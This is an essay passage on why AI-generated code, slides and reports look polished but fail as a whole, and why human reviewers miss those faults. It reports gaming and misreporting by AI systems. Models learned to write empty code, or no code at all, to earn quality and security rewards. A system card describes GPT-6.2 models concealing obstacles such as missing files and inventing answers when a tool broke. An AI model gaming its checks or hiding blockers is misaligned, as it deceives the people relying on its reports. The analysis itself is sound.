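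Later surveys also estimate how much time AI saves. Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* reports that for every ten hours people gain from AI, they spend about four correcting and clarifying its output. Taken at face value, that is still a net gain of six hours. In a more recent survey by BetterUp, 84% of leaders said that AI saved them time, 6.5 hours a week on average. Both companies sell products for managing workers, and both figures are again people's own estimates. The BetterUp figure also doesn't measure the effect on the people who receive the work.

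*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what makes a good coworker. One respondent, who got a lot of help from AI, wrote that "plausible-looking work" had become easy to produce and that verifying it was now the bottleneck. This person relied most on coworkers who caught wrong assumptions before the work went out. A single comment can't show how common this experience is, but the paper also cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38% had received workslop. The recipients estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it.

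Part of the explanation may be that senders don't check. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, though the figure doesn't show how often they did so. The survey also found that 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own, so the person who receives a report or slide deck often can't tell whether anyone has already read it through.

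## Why do AI models produce good parts and a poor whole?

Careless checking explains how poor work reaches other people, but not why the AI produced it. Researchers and developers blame missing context, the way companies train models, and the models' tendency to add rather than remove and their poor visual perception. Others blame the people who use the models. Most of the evidence comes from code, and little of it distinguishes between these causes.

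### Missing context

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project. It can read the code, but much of the knowledge that holds a project together isn't written there. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a 1985 argument by the computer scientist Peter Naur that developers carry this knowledge in their heads. Human newcomers acquire it over weeks by reading code and talking to colleagues. An agent without it may give a standard answer instead. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes agents proposing "textbook" solutions that look elegant in isolation but overlook the constraints of the particular system.

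The reviewer at Spatie blamed missing context for inconsistent code in the company's customer-support product. The AI had used a shared component to display form errors in about 12 files and copied the code into more than 15 others, because it made the choice afresh in each session. But shared code never depended on the code for a particular feature, although no rule forbade it. The reviewer would have chosen the same folder layout, so the AI may have followed a convention common to many projects. Missing context should do the most harm where a project departs from common practice.

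Two studies found no clear benefit from context files, which should help if missing context is the cause. Many developers now write these files, which contain plain-text instructions that an agent loads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. AI-generated files did no better than no file, and costs rose by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect in 288 runs with two agents. The agents failed because they chose the wrong pattern or connected the code incorrectly, and a context file would not have supplied what they lacked.

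Both experiments counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests. A file that stopped an agent from duplicating a helper function would not have changed the score, so these results are weak evidence about failures of the whole. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow the instructions in such files well, and that only the general overviews of the project were useless. Ghimire and Damian cite another experiment in which an architecture document made a model's code conform better to the intended design. Written context may therefore improve how well code fits the project more than it improves correctness.

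In an old project, the instructions and the code may disagree. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 written rules about which parts of a program may depend on which. The code already broke 33 of them when they were written, usually because of older code, and nearly all stayed broken. An agent working in such a project reads a rule and then finds code that breaks it.

Access to the whole work isn't always enough either. In *A good creator, but bad editor*, the blogger 0x4d44 describes giving Gemini 2.5 a 60,000-word novel, well within the amount of text it could process at once. The model summarized the novel well. But in a scene where a sick colleague recovers and turns up for work, it added a passage in which the colleague drops in to offer a cigarette, leaves, and only then arrives to explain the recovery. This is a single anecdote about an old model, but missing context can't explain the error.

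Ghimire and Damian cite a study that counts against blaming agents for poor structure. It found that the number of architectural smells (signs of poor structure) did not change after Java projects adopted agents. People may have caught the problems in review, or the agents may have done no worse than the developers.

### Rewards for what is easy to check

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and behavior that earns a reward becomes more likely. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard recipe in which a solution earns the reward only if it passes every test. Two passing solutions get the same reward even if one duplicates a function the project already has, so this training doesn't make the model more likely to write the tidier one.

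A solution can also pass its tests but fail to meet a wider requirement. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compares agents that build on developers' earlier changes with agents that build on their own earlier changes. In the parse_crontab project, an agent's fix passed its tests but left out names that the rest of the module would need. When later code used those names, 8 of 10 tests for an unrelated task failed. An agent that started from the developers' version solved the same task.

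This is a hand-picked case, but *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It examined later tasks that failed on code written by agents but succeeded on code written by people. The clearest predictors of these failures were subtle differences in how the code validated input and handled errors, which the tests for the original task may never have checked.

Also rewarding quality may not fix this, because models can learn to earn the reward without writing good code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of attempts to improve AI code, describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments because these got the best quality scores. In another project with an all-or-nothing security reward, models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure'".

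The best test of the reward explanation would be to train a model to write maintainable code, then measure the results with a method not used in training. Some researchers have built reward models, which score a language model's output during training, to judge readability and maintainability. The review found no well-documented study that trained a language model with one of these reward models and checked the code independently.

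*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) provides indirect evidence about the cause. It gave agents automatic measurements of their code's complexity during long runs. Across three benchmarks and four models, complexity became significantly less concentrated in a few functions, and the code was just as correct. So the models could structure code better than they did with only tests to guide them. But the experiment changed the feedback, not the training, so it supports a lack of feedback as the cause at least as well as it supports bad rewards.

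For prose and slides, human ratings often take the place of tests. Raters choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the language model's training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the answers raters choose tend to be the longer ones, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A language model trained this way would tend to add another paragraph or slide.

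How much this affects current models is unclear. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the length bias in human ratings was consistent but modest. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), several newer reward models penalize verbosity, and some score a short wrong answer above a correct one. Raters sometimes have good reason to want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods for removing the bias that more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer response.

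These findings concern only length. Raters may also reward the look of completeness, such as a full set of headings, but the findings don't show that. Companies can also train models for more than looks. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra specifically for professional work, and that the model makes slides that convey key points succinctly in a structured narrative. If independent tests confirmed this, it would suggest that poor decks were due in large part to what earlier training rewarded.

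### Adding more readily than removing

An author can usually add a branch of code or a paragraph without disturbing what is already there. Removing or merging something requires knowing what else depends on it, and a mistake can break a test that used to pass. An agent that succeeds by passing tests therefore has a reason to add rather than remove or merge, even if it has no other preference for adding.

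Orlanski and colleagues observed that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions. In their experiment, the average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7 as the agents extended their own work. In the code-search task, one function grew to 117 lines, with branches for each kind of rule chained inside a single loop.

Some of that growth was legitimate, since the requirements grew too. But models also delete content that should stay, as they did during repeated editing in the experiment by Laban and colleagues. The problem may be less that models are reluctant to delete than that they judge poorly what can go.

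People also tend to add rather than remove. Ghimire and Damian cite research showing that context files keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions. When an AI makes a mistake, developers usually add another prohibition.

Normal review standards may make the problem worse. Ghimire and Damian also cite a study in which the most helpful rules for agents were prohibitions such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the maintainers behind FrontierCode can require a solution to change only what is necessary. Such rules make sense for a single change because they leave the reviewer less to read. But an agent that follows them will leave duplicated code in place, and after a hundred such changes someone has to be assigned to clean up separately.

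### Weak perception of the finished page

A model often makes a slide or a web page by writing code, which another program turns into an image. Faults can appear in the image even if the code is valid. *EditPPT* (2026) lists several that checking each object individually can't detect, such as text that overflows its box or a shape that covers another. *MM-WebAgent* (2026) describes the same problem on web pages, where individually correct images and charts can be clipped or misaligned once they share a layout.

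A model that never receives the image has to predict all this from the code. *ReDeck* (2026), a slide-making system, instead renders the slide after every edit and undoes any edit that makes the layout worse. In its case study, it removed all the layout faults from a draft that started with three, while a version that checked the rendered slide only between rounds of edits let new faults build up.

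The image helps only if the model can interpret it, and models still make mistakes that people find absurd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with it than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models had consistent weaknesses on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

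Kelly and colleagues then counted a model as successful only if it was right on every repeated try and every close variant of the same question. The average for the five best models fell to 86%. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97^4). The same arithmetic applies to a deck of slides, where one bad slide can spoil the result.

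The 73% figure doesn't mean that perception causes most faults in AI work. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem shocking. The questions also concern pictures someone else supplied, whereas a designer needs the model to judge a page it has just made.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *ScreenProof*. They inserted faults into phone screens by changing the code, then asked models to mark anything wrong on the screenshot without a reference design to compare it with.

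| Task | Results across five frontier models |
|---|---|
| Answer design questions in words | 28–31 of 31 correct |
| Name the fault inside a marked box | 41–59 of 70 correct |
| Find a text layout fault on an unmarked screen | 47–72% found |
| Find one icon that doesn't match the others | 5–19% found |
| Leave a sound AI-generated screen alone | 18–82% wrongly flagged |

The models did well on the rules of design but were much worse at noticing when a screen broke them. The mismatched icon is the hardest case in the table. It is a failure of the whole screen, because the icon looks fine until someone compares it with its neighbors. A model that reviews its own page this way will miss many such faults and may change parts that were sound. Training can reduce some of this weakness. A small model that Sun and colleagues trained on faulty screens wrongly flagged only 9% of the generated screens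 that had no faults, but it still found only 5% of the mismatched icons.

Poor perception can't explain failures in code or in a report's argument. It also doesn't explain the crowded search screen on margaretamade's intranet, where each button was legible and the problem was what the buttons did.

### Is the fault in how people use AI?

Perhaps the models are good enough, but people use them badly by making a vague request and passing on the first attempt unedited. METR's agents also had one attempt and no feedback from a maintainer. If poor use is the main cause, the same model should produce a sound whole when it has a clear brief and someone to correct it.

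Better instructions help. Spatie's reviewer thought a short list of rules would have prevented most of the problems in the company's product. Orlanski and colleagues asked agents to write a plan before any code, which cut GPT-5.5's average erosion (the share of complexity in overgrown functions) from 0.49 to 0.29. But the plan, like their list of bad habits to avoid, did little to slow the decay. With the plan, GPT-5.5 also passed every test at fewer stages, 8.2% compared with 14.8% without it.

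Vague requests can't be the whole explanation, because problems remain when requests are detailed, and adding requirements can even make the work fail more tests. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which the share of tests that agents passed dropped by 27 percentage points on average as the task added structural requirements, such as fixed layers. In another study they cite, more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, and detailed prompts didn't prevent it.

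It is also hard to separate failures caused by bad use from those caused by a weak model. Users can only write down the requirements they think of. The developer who wanted a bug fixed in the mail program might not have thought to say that the fix mustn't disrupt how everyone reads mail, but an experienced colleague would have known. A fair test would give the same short request to an AI and to a skilled person new to the project, let both ask questions and revise, and have maintainers judge the results without knowing which was which.

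### Long AI work that does hold together

0x4d44 suggested that models may never be able to keep a long work consistent. Results in mathematics have since provided strong evidence against such a general limit. Kelly and colleagues point to two from 2026. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

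A long proof has many parts that must fit together. In Lean, each lemma (an intermediate result) has an exact statement of its assumptions and conclusion. Whenever a later step uses the lemma, Lean checks that the assumptions hold there. If they don't, it rejects the proof and reports where the problem is. Lean therefore checks how the parts fit together as strictly as it checks the parts themselves, and reviewers don't have to remember the details of early lemmas while reading later ones.

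Making repeated attempts raises the chance of getting a work without misfits. In the first section's example, a work with 190 pairs of parts, each with a 99% chance of fitting, had about a 15% chance of being free of misfits. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is free of them is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. This helps only if something can identify the good attempt. Lean can do this automatically for proofs, so an AI system can keep searching until a proof passes, and it can repair a rejected step instead of starting again. If the attempts were 20 drafts of a consultant's report, a person would have to read them all.

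Most software falls in between. Tests can run automatically too, but they cover only the cases someone chose, while a Lean proof covers every case its theorem describes. No test in the mail program covered how people normally read their mail.

Even so, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean will also accept a correct proof that is full of duplicated lemmas and needless detours.

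The proofs show that AI can make a very long work consistent when a machine can check all of it. They are much weaker evidence about slide decks or policy reports, because nobody can state exactly what such a work has to achieve. A rough substitute, such as a quality score, can lead the search to the wrong result, as it did for the model that learned to submit empty code.

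## Why are these errors hard for a reviewer to see?

The proof checker Lean rejects a proof whose steps don't fit together, but in most other work a person has to notice when the parts don't fit. Reviewers seldom have time to check everything, and many use polish to decide where to look closely. This used to be sensible, because an author who chose clear names and laid out a table neatly had usually also spent time getting the work right. AI produces clear names and neat tables whether or not anyone has spent that time.

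### How polish stops being informative

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows what reviewers lose. Suppose that 20% of submissions are faulty, and that 80% of sound work looks polished but only 20% of faulty work does. The chance that a polished piece is faulty is then:

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6%

If AI raises the polished share to 95% of sound work and 90% of faulty work, the same calculation gives 0.18 / 0.94, so about 19% of polished work is faulty, although no more work is faulty than before. A polished piece is then almost as likely to be faulty as a piece picked at random.

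| Out of 1,000 submissions | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and sound | 640 | 760 |
| Polished and faulty | 40 | 180 |
| Unpolished and sound | 160 | 40 |
| Unpolished and faulty | 160 | 20 |

A hypothetical reviewer reads unpolished work closely, catches every fault in it, and approves polished work after a glance. Without AI, this reviewer reads 320 pieces closely and approves 40 faulty ones. With AI, the reviewer reads only 60 closely and approves 180 faulty ones. The job is now easier, so the reviewer may not find out that the results are worse until somebody uses the work.

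AI could offset this by making fewer mistakes, but the share of faulty submissions would have to fall from 20% to about 6% for polished work to be as safe as before.

These percentages are hypothetical, and real reviewers also use other cues, such as how much they trust the author. But Orlanski and colleagues' experiment shows that the structure of AI code can get worse while its individual lines look about as tidy as before.

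### What practitioners report

Many developers describe polish as a trap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a random sample of 3,100 relevant blog articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, drawn from a collection of 38,709. An AI model labeled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then turned the labels, mostly by hand, into a theory of how 26 factors, such as reviewer skill and code volume, affect one another.

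According to the theory, polish leads reviewers to read less deeply, so they find fewer faults. One practitioner wrote that reviewers "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". If that is right, a quick approval of polished code is a sign that the reviewer read less of it. Managers who see review times fall may mistake this for efficiency. High volume also makes reviewers skim, but polish could mislead even a reviewer with plenty of time.

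Polish needn't mislead reviewers forever if they are skeptical, though this makes them slower. Some treat AI code as the work of a confident but only moderately competent junior developer, and one reported reading every line "like it's a puzzle". Reviewers who have seen an AI give different results from one run to the next are also more suspicious.

Agarwal and colleagues call this a proposed theory that others still have to test. Their sources are opinions, and AI models or companies with something to sell may have written some of them. The figure of 3,100 reflects how widely the researchers looked, not how many people agreed with any one claim.

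### What a list of changed lines leaves out

A list of changed lines makes duplication hard to notice. Anyone reviewing the second copy of Spatie's function for turning a time into a phrase would have seen a short function that worked. The first copy was elsewhere, so the reviewer would have had to remember it or search for it. Few people search for a duplicate without a reason to suspect one.

Missing code is even harder to see. Suppose a change lets customers delete their accounts. It removes the profile, the saved addresses and the login, but it doesn't cancel the subscription, so the company keeps charging the customer's card. Every line in the change is correct, so to catch the fault, the reviewer has to think of everything that deleting an account should involve and compare that list with the code.

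People often fail to notice that such a list is incomplete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to a catch-all category for other problems. When several major causes were removed from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but people who saw the shorter version put it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

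Later experiments reproduced the effect, though psychologists disagree about its cause. Nobody in the original study was reviewing code or AI work, so applying the finding here is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a tidy change that handles only three parts of a task can look as complete as the shortened diagram did.

### Obstacles the AI doesn't mention

Sometimes the reviewer is missing information about how the AI did the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception".

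The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports figures from the system card in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra concealed obstacles to its work 22% of the time, up from 11% for its predecessor, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did so 24% of the time. When a search tool was broken, the rate of made-up answers rose from about 8% to 23%.

Suppose a manager asks for a summary of complaints from four regional offices, and the file from one office is missing. The AI writes the summary from the other three and reports that it has finished. Every figure matches its source and the totals add up. A reviewer who checks each number will find no error, because the fault is that one office was left out. The reviewer has to count the offices or read the record of what the AI did to discover the omission.

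The percentages apply only to cases where something went wrong, so they don't mean that a fifth of the model's work conceals a problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. But a reader who sees only the finished summary often can't tell which tool or instructions produced it.

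### An intent the author may never have had

A reviewer can't judge whether work fits its purpose without knowing the purpose. Suppose an AI writes a refund function that refuses any request made more than 30 days after the sale. The company might have a 30-day policy, or the AI might have picked 30 because many shops use it. The code is the same and runs correctly either way.

If a colleague wrote the function, the reviewer could ask where the limit came from, but if the colleague submitted an AI's code without thinking about the limit, perhaps nobody chose it.

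The reviewer could ask the AI, but in a new session it would have no memory of the choice. It would have to work out a reason from the code, as the reviewer does, and might settle on a plausible one unrelated to the original decision. The answer may also be hard to use. 极客公园 recounts that the developer Theo Browne asked GPT-6.2 Astra why part of a project had become slow and received four paragraphs about how a package manager stores files. Claude Opus 5.5 replied that Browne's solid-state drive was too slow.

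Agarwal and colleagues propose that lost intent slows review, because reviewers must reconstruct the purpose, and makes reviewers less motivated. They also propose that even reviewers who make a full effort find fewer faults, because they have no clear standard for what counts as correct. Security reviewers face the same difficulty. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, the greatest danger is in code that enforces a company's rules, such as those on access and payments. SRLabs is a security consultancy that sells code audits, so it has an interest in the claim, but its reasoning is sound because a reviewer can't work out from general programming knowledge who should be allowed to approve a payment.

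The intent behind people's code can also be lost when the author leaves or forgets. With an AI's code, a reviewer may be able to see the intent clearly if somebody attached a detailed request to the change. The problem arises when the request was short and the AI filled in the rest.

### Mistaking familiarity for understanding

Reviewers may also fail to notice that they haven't understood a change. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who work without AI have to understand unfamiliar code to change it successfully. Someone who reviews an AI's change after it has passed the tests can approve it without understanding it, and no objective check will reveal this.

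Reviewers of human code could always do the same. The bigger difference is that a human author had to understand the code at least well enough to write it. When an AI writes the code, it may be merged before any person has understood it.

Spinellis connects this with the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. In the first experiment of *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood various devices. The students lowered their ratings after writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. The sample was tiny, but Rozenblit and Keil repeated the result with other groups, and later researchers found the same pattern for government policies.

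The illusion was strongest for knowledge of how things work, and weaker for facts and procedures. Reviewers need the first kind of knowledge to predict how one part of a program will affect another, but Spinellis suggests only that the illusion could well apply to code. Based on the original experiment, reviewers could also test their understanding by trying to explain a change step by step. If they can't, they probably haven't understood it.

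A weaker argument in the same essay uses the Dunning–Kruger effect to conclude that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI code. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, ran four studies with between 45 and 140 students each. Students in the lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Other researchers can reproduce this pattern, but Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested 929 people and attributed most of it to statistics, since people who score very low on any noisy test tend to overestimate themselves. Junior programmers may well miss more faults because they know less, whether or not they are unusually overconfident.

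### Does fluent work feel true?

Psychologists use "fluency" for how easily a person takes something in. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared every time, and the students came to rate those as more likely to be true. The usual explanation is that repetition increases fluency, which people take as a sign of truth. Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies found a moderate effect.

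In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. The difference was small, and later work suggests that color contrast affects judgments of truth less reliably than repetition does.

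A claim can seem truer when it is easy to read, but there is little reason to think that making work harder to read would lead reviewers to check it better. In *Overcoming Intuition*, Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three trick questions. Of those who read them in a normal font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. But Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, involving over 7,000 people in all, and found no effect.

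AI writing may not be especially fluent. Cekini and colleagues predicted almost the same reading times for news articles and their AI rewrites. At work, AI text often replaces a colleague's hurried draft, and it may be more fluent than that, but their experiment didn't include such drafts.

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from people. The programmers overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and those who preferred its answers often mentioned that they were complete and well written. But the study used an old model. It also didn't include the same wrong answers in clumsy prose, so it can't show how many errors the programmers missed because of the writing.

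Polish can mislead a reviewer even without any of these effects. In the Bayes' rule calculation, the reviewer's mistake was to keep relying on a cue that had once worked, and people can make that mistake no matter how the text feels to read.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had 12 people look for tools in cluttered images like those from an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

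Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips of the finger by people who had got used to answering "no". When they let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, it persisted even when people could make corrections. The most convincing test took place in a hospital, where Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read only those 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

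People who rarely find a target seem to miss it mainly because they demand stronger evidence before they report one, not necessarily because they get worse at telling it from its background. A code reviewer who has approved 50 good changes in a row might likewise dismiss an oddity in the next one that they would have questioned if more of the earlier changes had been bad.

Applying this finding about images to code is an inference, and faults in AI code aren't always rare. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only about four in ten of the AI changes that had passed the tests. A reviewer with that experience has good reason to stay alert. The effect is more likely to matter for unusual kinds of fault, such as a repair that works but disrupts how everyone reads their mail, and for later models that make fewer mistakes.

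With better models, far fewer faults would still get past reviewers, even though reviewers would miss a larger share of the faults that remained. If the miss rates from the baggage experiment applied to 1,000 submissions, reviewers would miss 35 of 500 faults when half the submissions were faulty, 16 of 100 when a tenth were, and 3 of 10 when one in a hundred was. Between the first case and the last, the number of faults would fall by a factor of 50 and the number missed by a factor of about 12.

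### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right, but the students knew from their training that the gauges were always right.

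When the computer failed to alert students to an event, they missed it 41% of the time (an error of omission), compared with 3% for students who had no computer. When the computer recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time (an error of commission).

The finding has held up in many settings, including among professional pilots, but the size of the effect varies widely. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, mostly of medical decisions. In the studies they could combine, wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a much smaller effect than in the simulator. The same systems often improved decisions on average, so relying on them wasn't always a mistake.

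Experienced reviewers also miss these errors, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

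Spinellis applies the same distinction to code. A reviewer who accepts a duplicated routine because the AI wrote it that way commits an error of commission. A reviewer who doesn't notice a missing error handler or test, because the AI didn't provide or mention one, commits an error of omission. Errors of omission can also involve plainly visible code. If an agent lists two risks when describing its change, a reviewer might check those two and overlook a third a few lines further down.

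The radiologists and the students could check the advice against something independent, such as an image or a gauge. A code reviewer often checks the AI's code against the AI's own description and tests that the AI may also have written. Agreement among the code, description and tests is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source, because all three can rest on the same misunderstanding of the task. The experiments on computer advice can't show how much worse this makes the problem, if at all.

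People who distrust AI don't always check its work. SRLabs cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it to their project.

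## How well do reviewers catch errors in AI work, and does knowing the source help?

A reviewer who distrusts AI may reject more of its work without getting better at finding faults. An experiment can detect this only if it measures how reviewers treat sound work as well as faulty work.

### How to measure detection

Psychologists describe detection with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty work that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound work they flag. If the reviewer rejects everything they flag and accepts the rest, the false-acceptance rate is 1 − H and the false-rejection rate is F.

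H means little by itself, since a reviewer who refuses everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory therefore combines the rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The theory assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer some impression of how faulty it is. Impressions of sound and faulty work form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer flags anything above a threshold. d' is the distance between the centers of the curves. A more suspicious reviewer lowers the threshold, which raises both H and F but leaves d' unchanged.

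A reviewer who flags 80% of bad work (H) and 20% of good work (F) has a d' of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If the reviewer only becomes more suspicious, d' stays at 1.68. H can then rise to 90%, where z is 1.28, but z(F) becomes 1.28 − 1.68 = −0.40, which means F rises to about 34%. If H rose to 90% while F stayed at 20%, d' would be 2.12, and the reviewer would have become better at telling good work from bad.

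Whether the extra suspicion is worth having depends on how common faults are.

| Out of 1,000 submissions | Faults missed | Sound work refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faulty, usual threshold | 40 | 160 |
| 20% faulty, more suspicious | 20 | 275 |
| 60% faulty, usual threshold | 120 | 80 |
| 60% faulty, more suspicious | 60 | 138 |

When a fifth of the work is faulty, the reviewer refuses almost six more sound pieces for every additional fault caught. When 60% is faulty, roughly the share of test-passing AI changes that METR's maintainers refused, the reviewer refuses about one more sound piece per additional fault. So a source label, a notice that a person or an AI produced the work, could be useful even if it didn't help the reviewer tell faulty work from sound work, as long as AI work was faulty more often than human work. Where AI work is as good as human work, a label that makes reviewers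 suspicious mostly adds refusals.

Calculating either rate requires knowing which pieces are faulty. METR's study gives only a rough idea of F, because maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, and most of those were presumably sound. It gives no hit rate, because the maintainers' verdict was the standard for judging the changes. Many of the experiments on source labels record what reviewers look at or how highly they rate the code, not whether they detect errors.

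### Does a label change the decision?

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano et al., 2026) is the largest experiment to check decisions against known faults. The researchers asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit suggested in reply to a reviewer's comment, which platforms such as GitHub let developers accept with one click. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labelled as human or AI. Each developer saw only one combination, and the researchers knew whether the revision was correct.

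Developers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The label had no statistically significant effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

Singh and colleagues had expected complexity to matter because it leaves reviewers uncertain and short of attention, so they rely on shortcuts and whatever suggestion is in front of them. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents put more and more logic into a few large functions as they extend their own programs. If the result from small revisions carries over, reviewers will let more errors through as such a program grows, whoever they think wrote it.

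The experiment found no label effect, but this is only limited evidence that labels make no difference. If the developers were split evenly between the labels, each group had about 190 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to about 10 percentage points in their acceptance rates. The groups were presumably smaller for incorrect revisions alone, so it could have missed a larger difference there. The result makes a big effect unlikely, but the experiment would probably not have detected a label effect that prevented one false acceptance in twenty.

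A larger study of ratings found a similar result. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. Each piece came with a description that said whether the author had used AI and whether they were an entry-level engineer or a principal engineer, which is several ranks higher. The researchers assigned these details at random, so any difference in the ratings had to come from them.

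The AI label didn't change the ratings of the code or its author, or the number of comments. But the same engineers rated identical code as lower quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior author. This effect was small, between a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation. The absence of an AI effect is more convincing because the method could detect such a small bias from a line of text about the author.

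Some engineers may not have noticed the AI label, since it was part of a short message and nobody tested whether they had read it. At least some did notice, because they mentioned AI in 12% of their written feedback on labeled code and 3% of their feedback on unlabeled code.

Researchers had planted eight bugs across three of the four pieces of code. Butler and colleagues didn't score how many of them the engineers found. Doing so would have answered much of this section's question, because they had 1,788 reviews of known faults under random labels. Some participants left no comments at all, even on code with planted bugs, which suggests that the hit rate wasn't high. Partway through, the researchers made at least one comment compulsory.

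### Why older studies found a penalty

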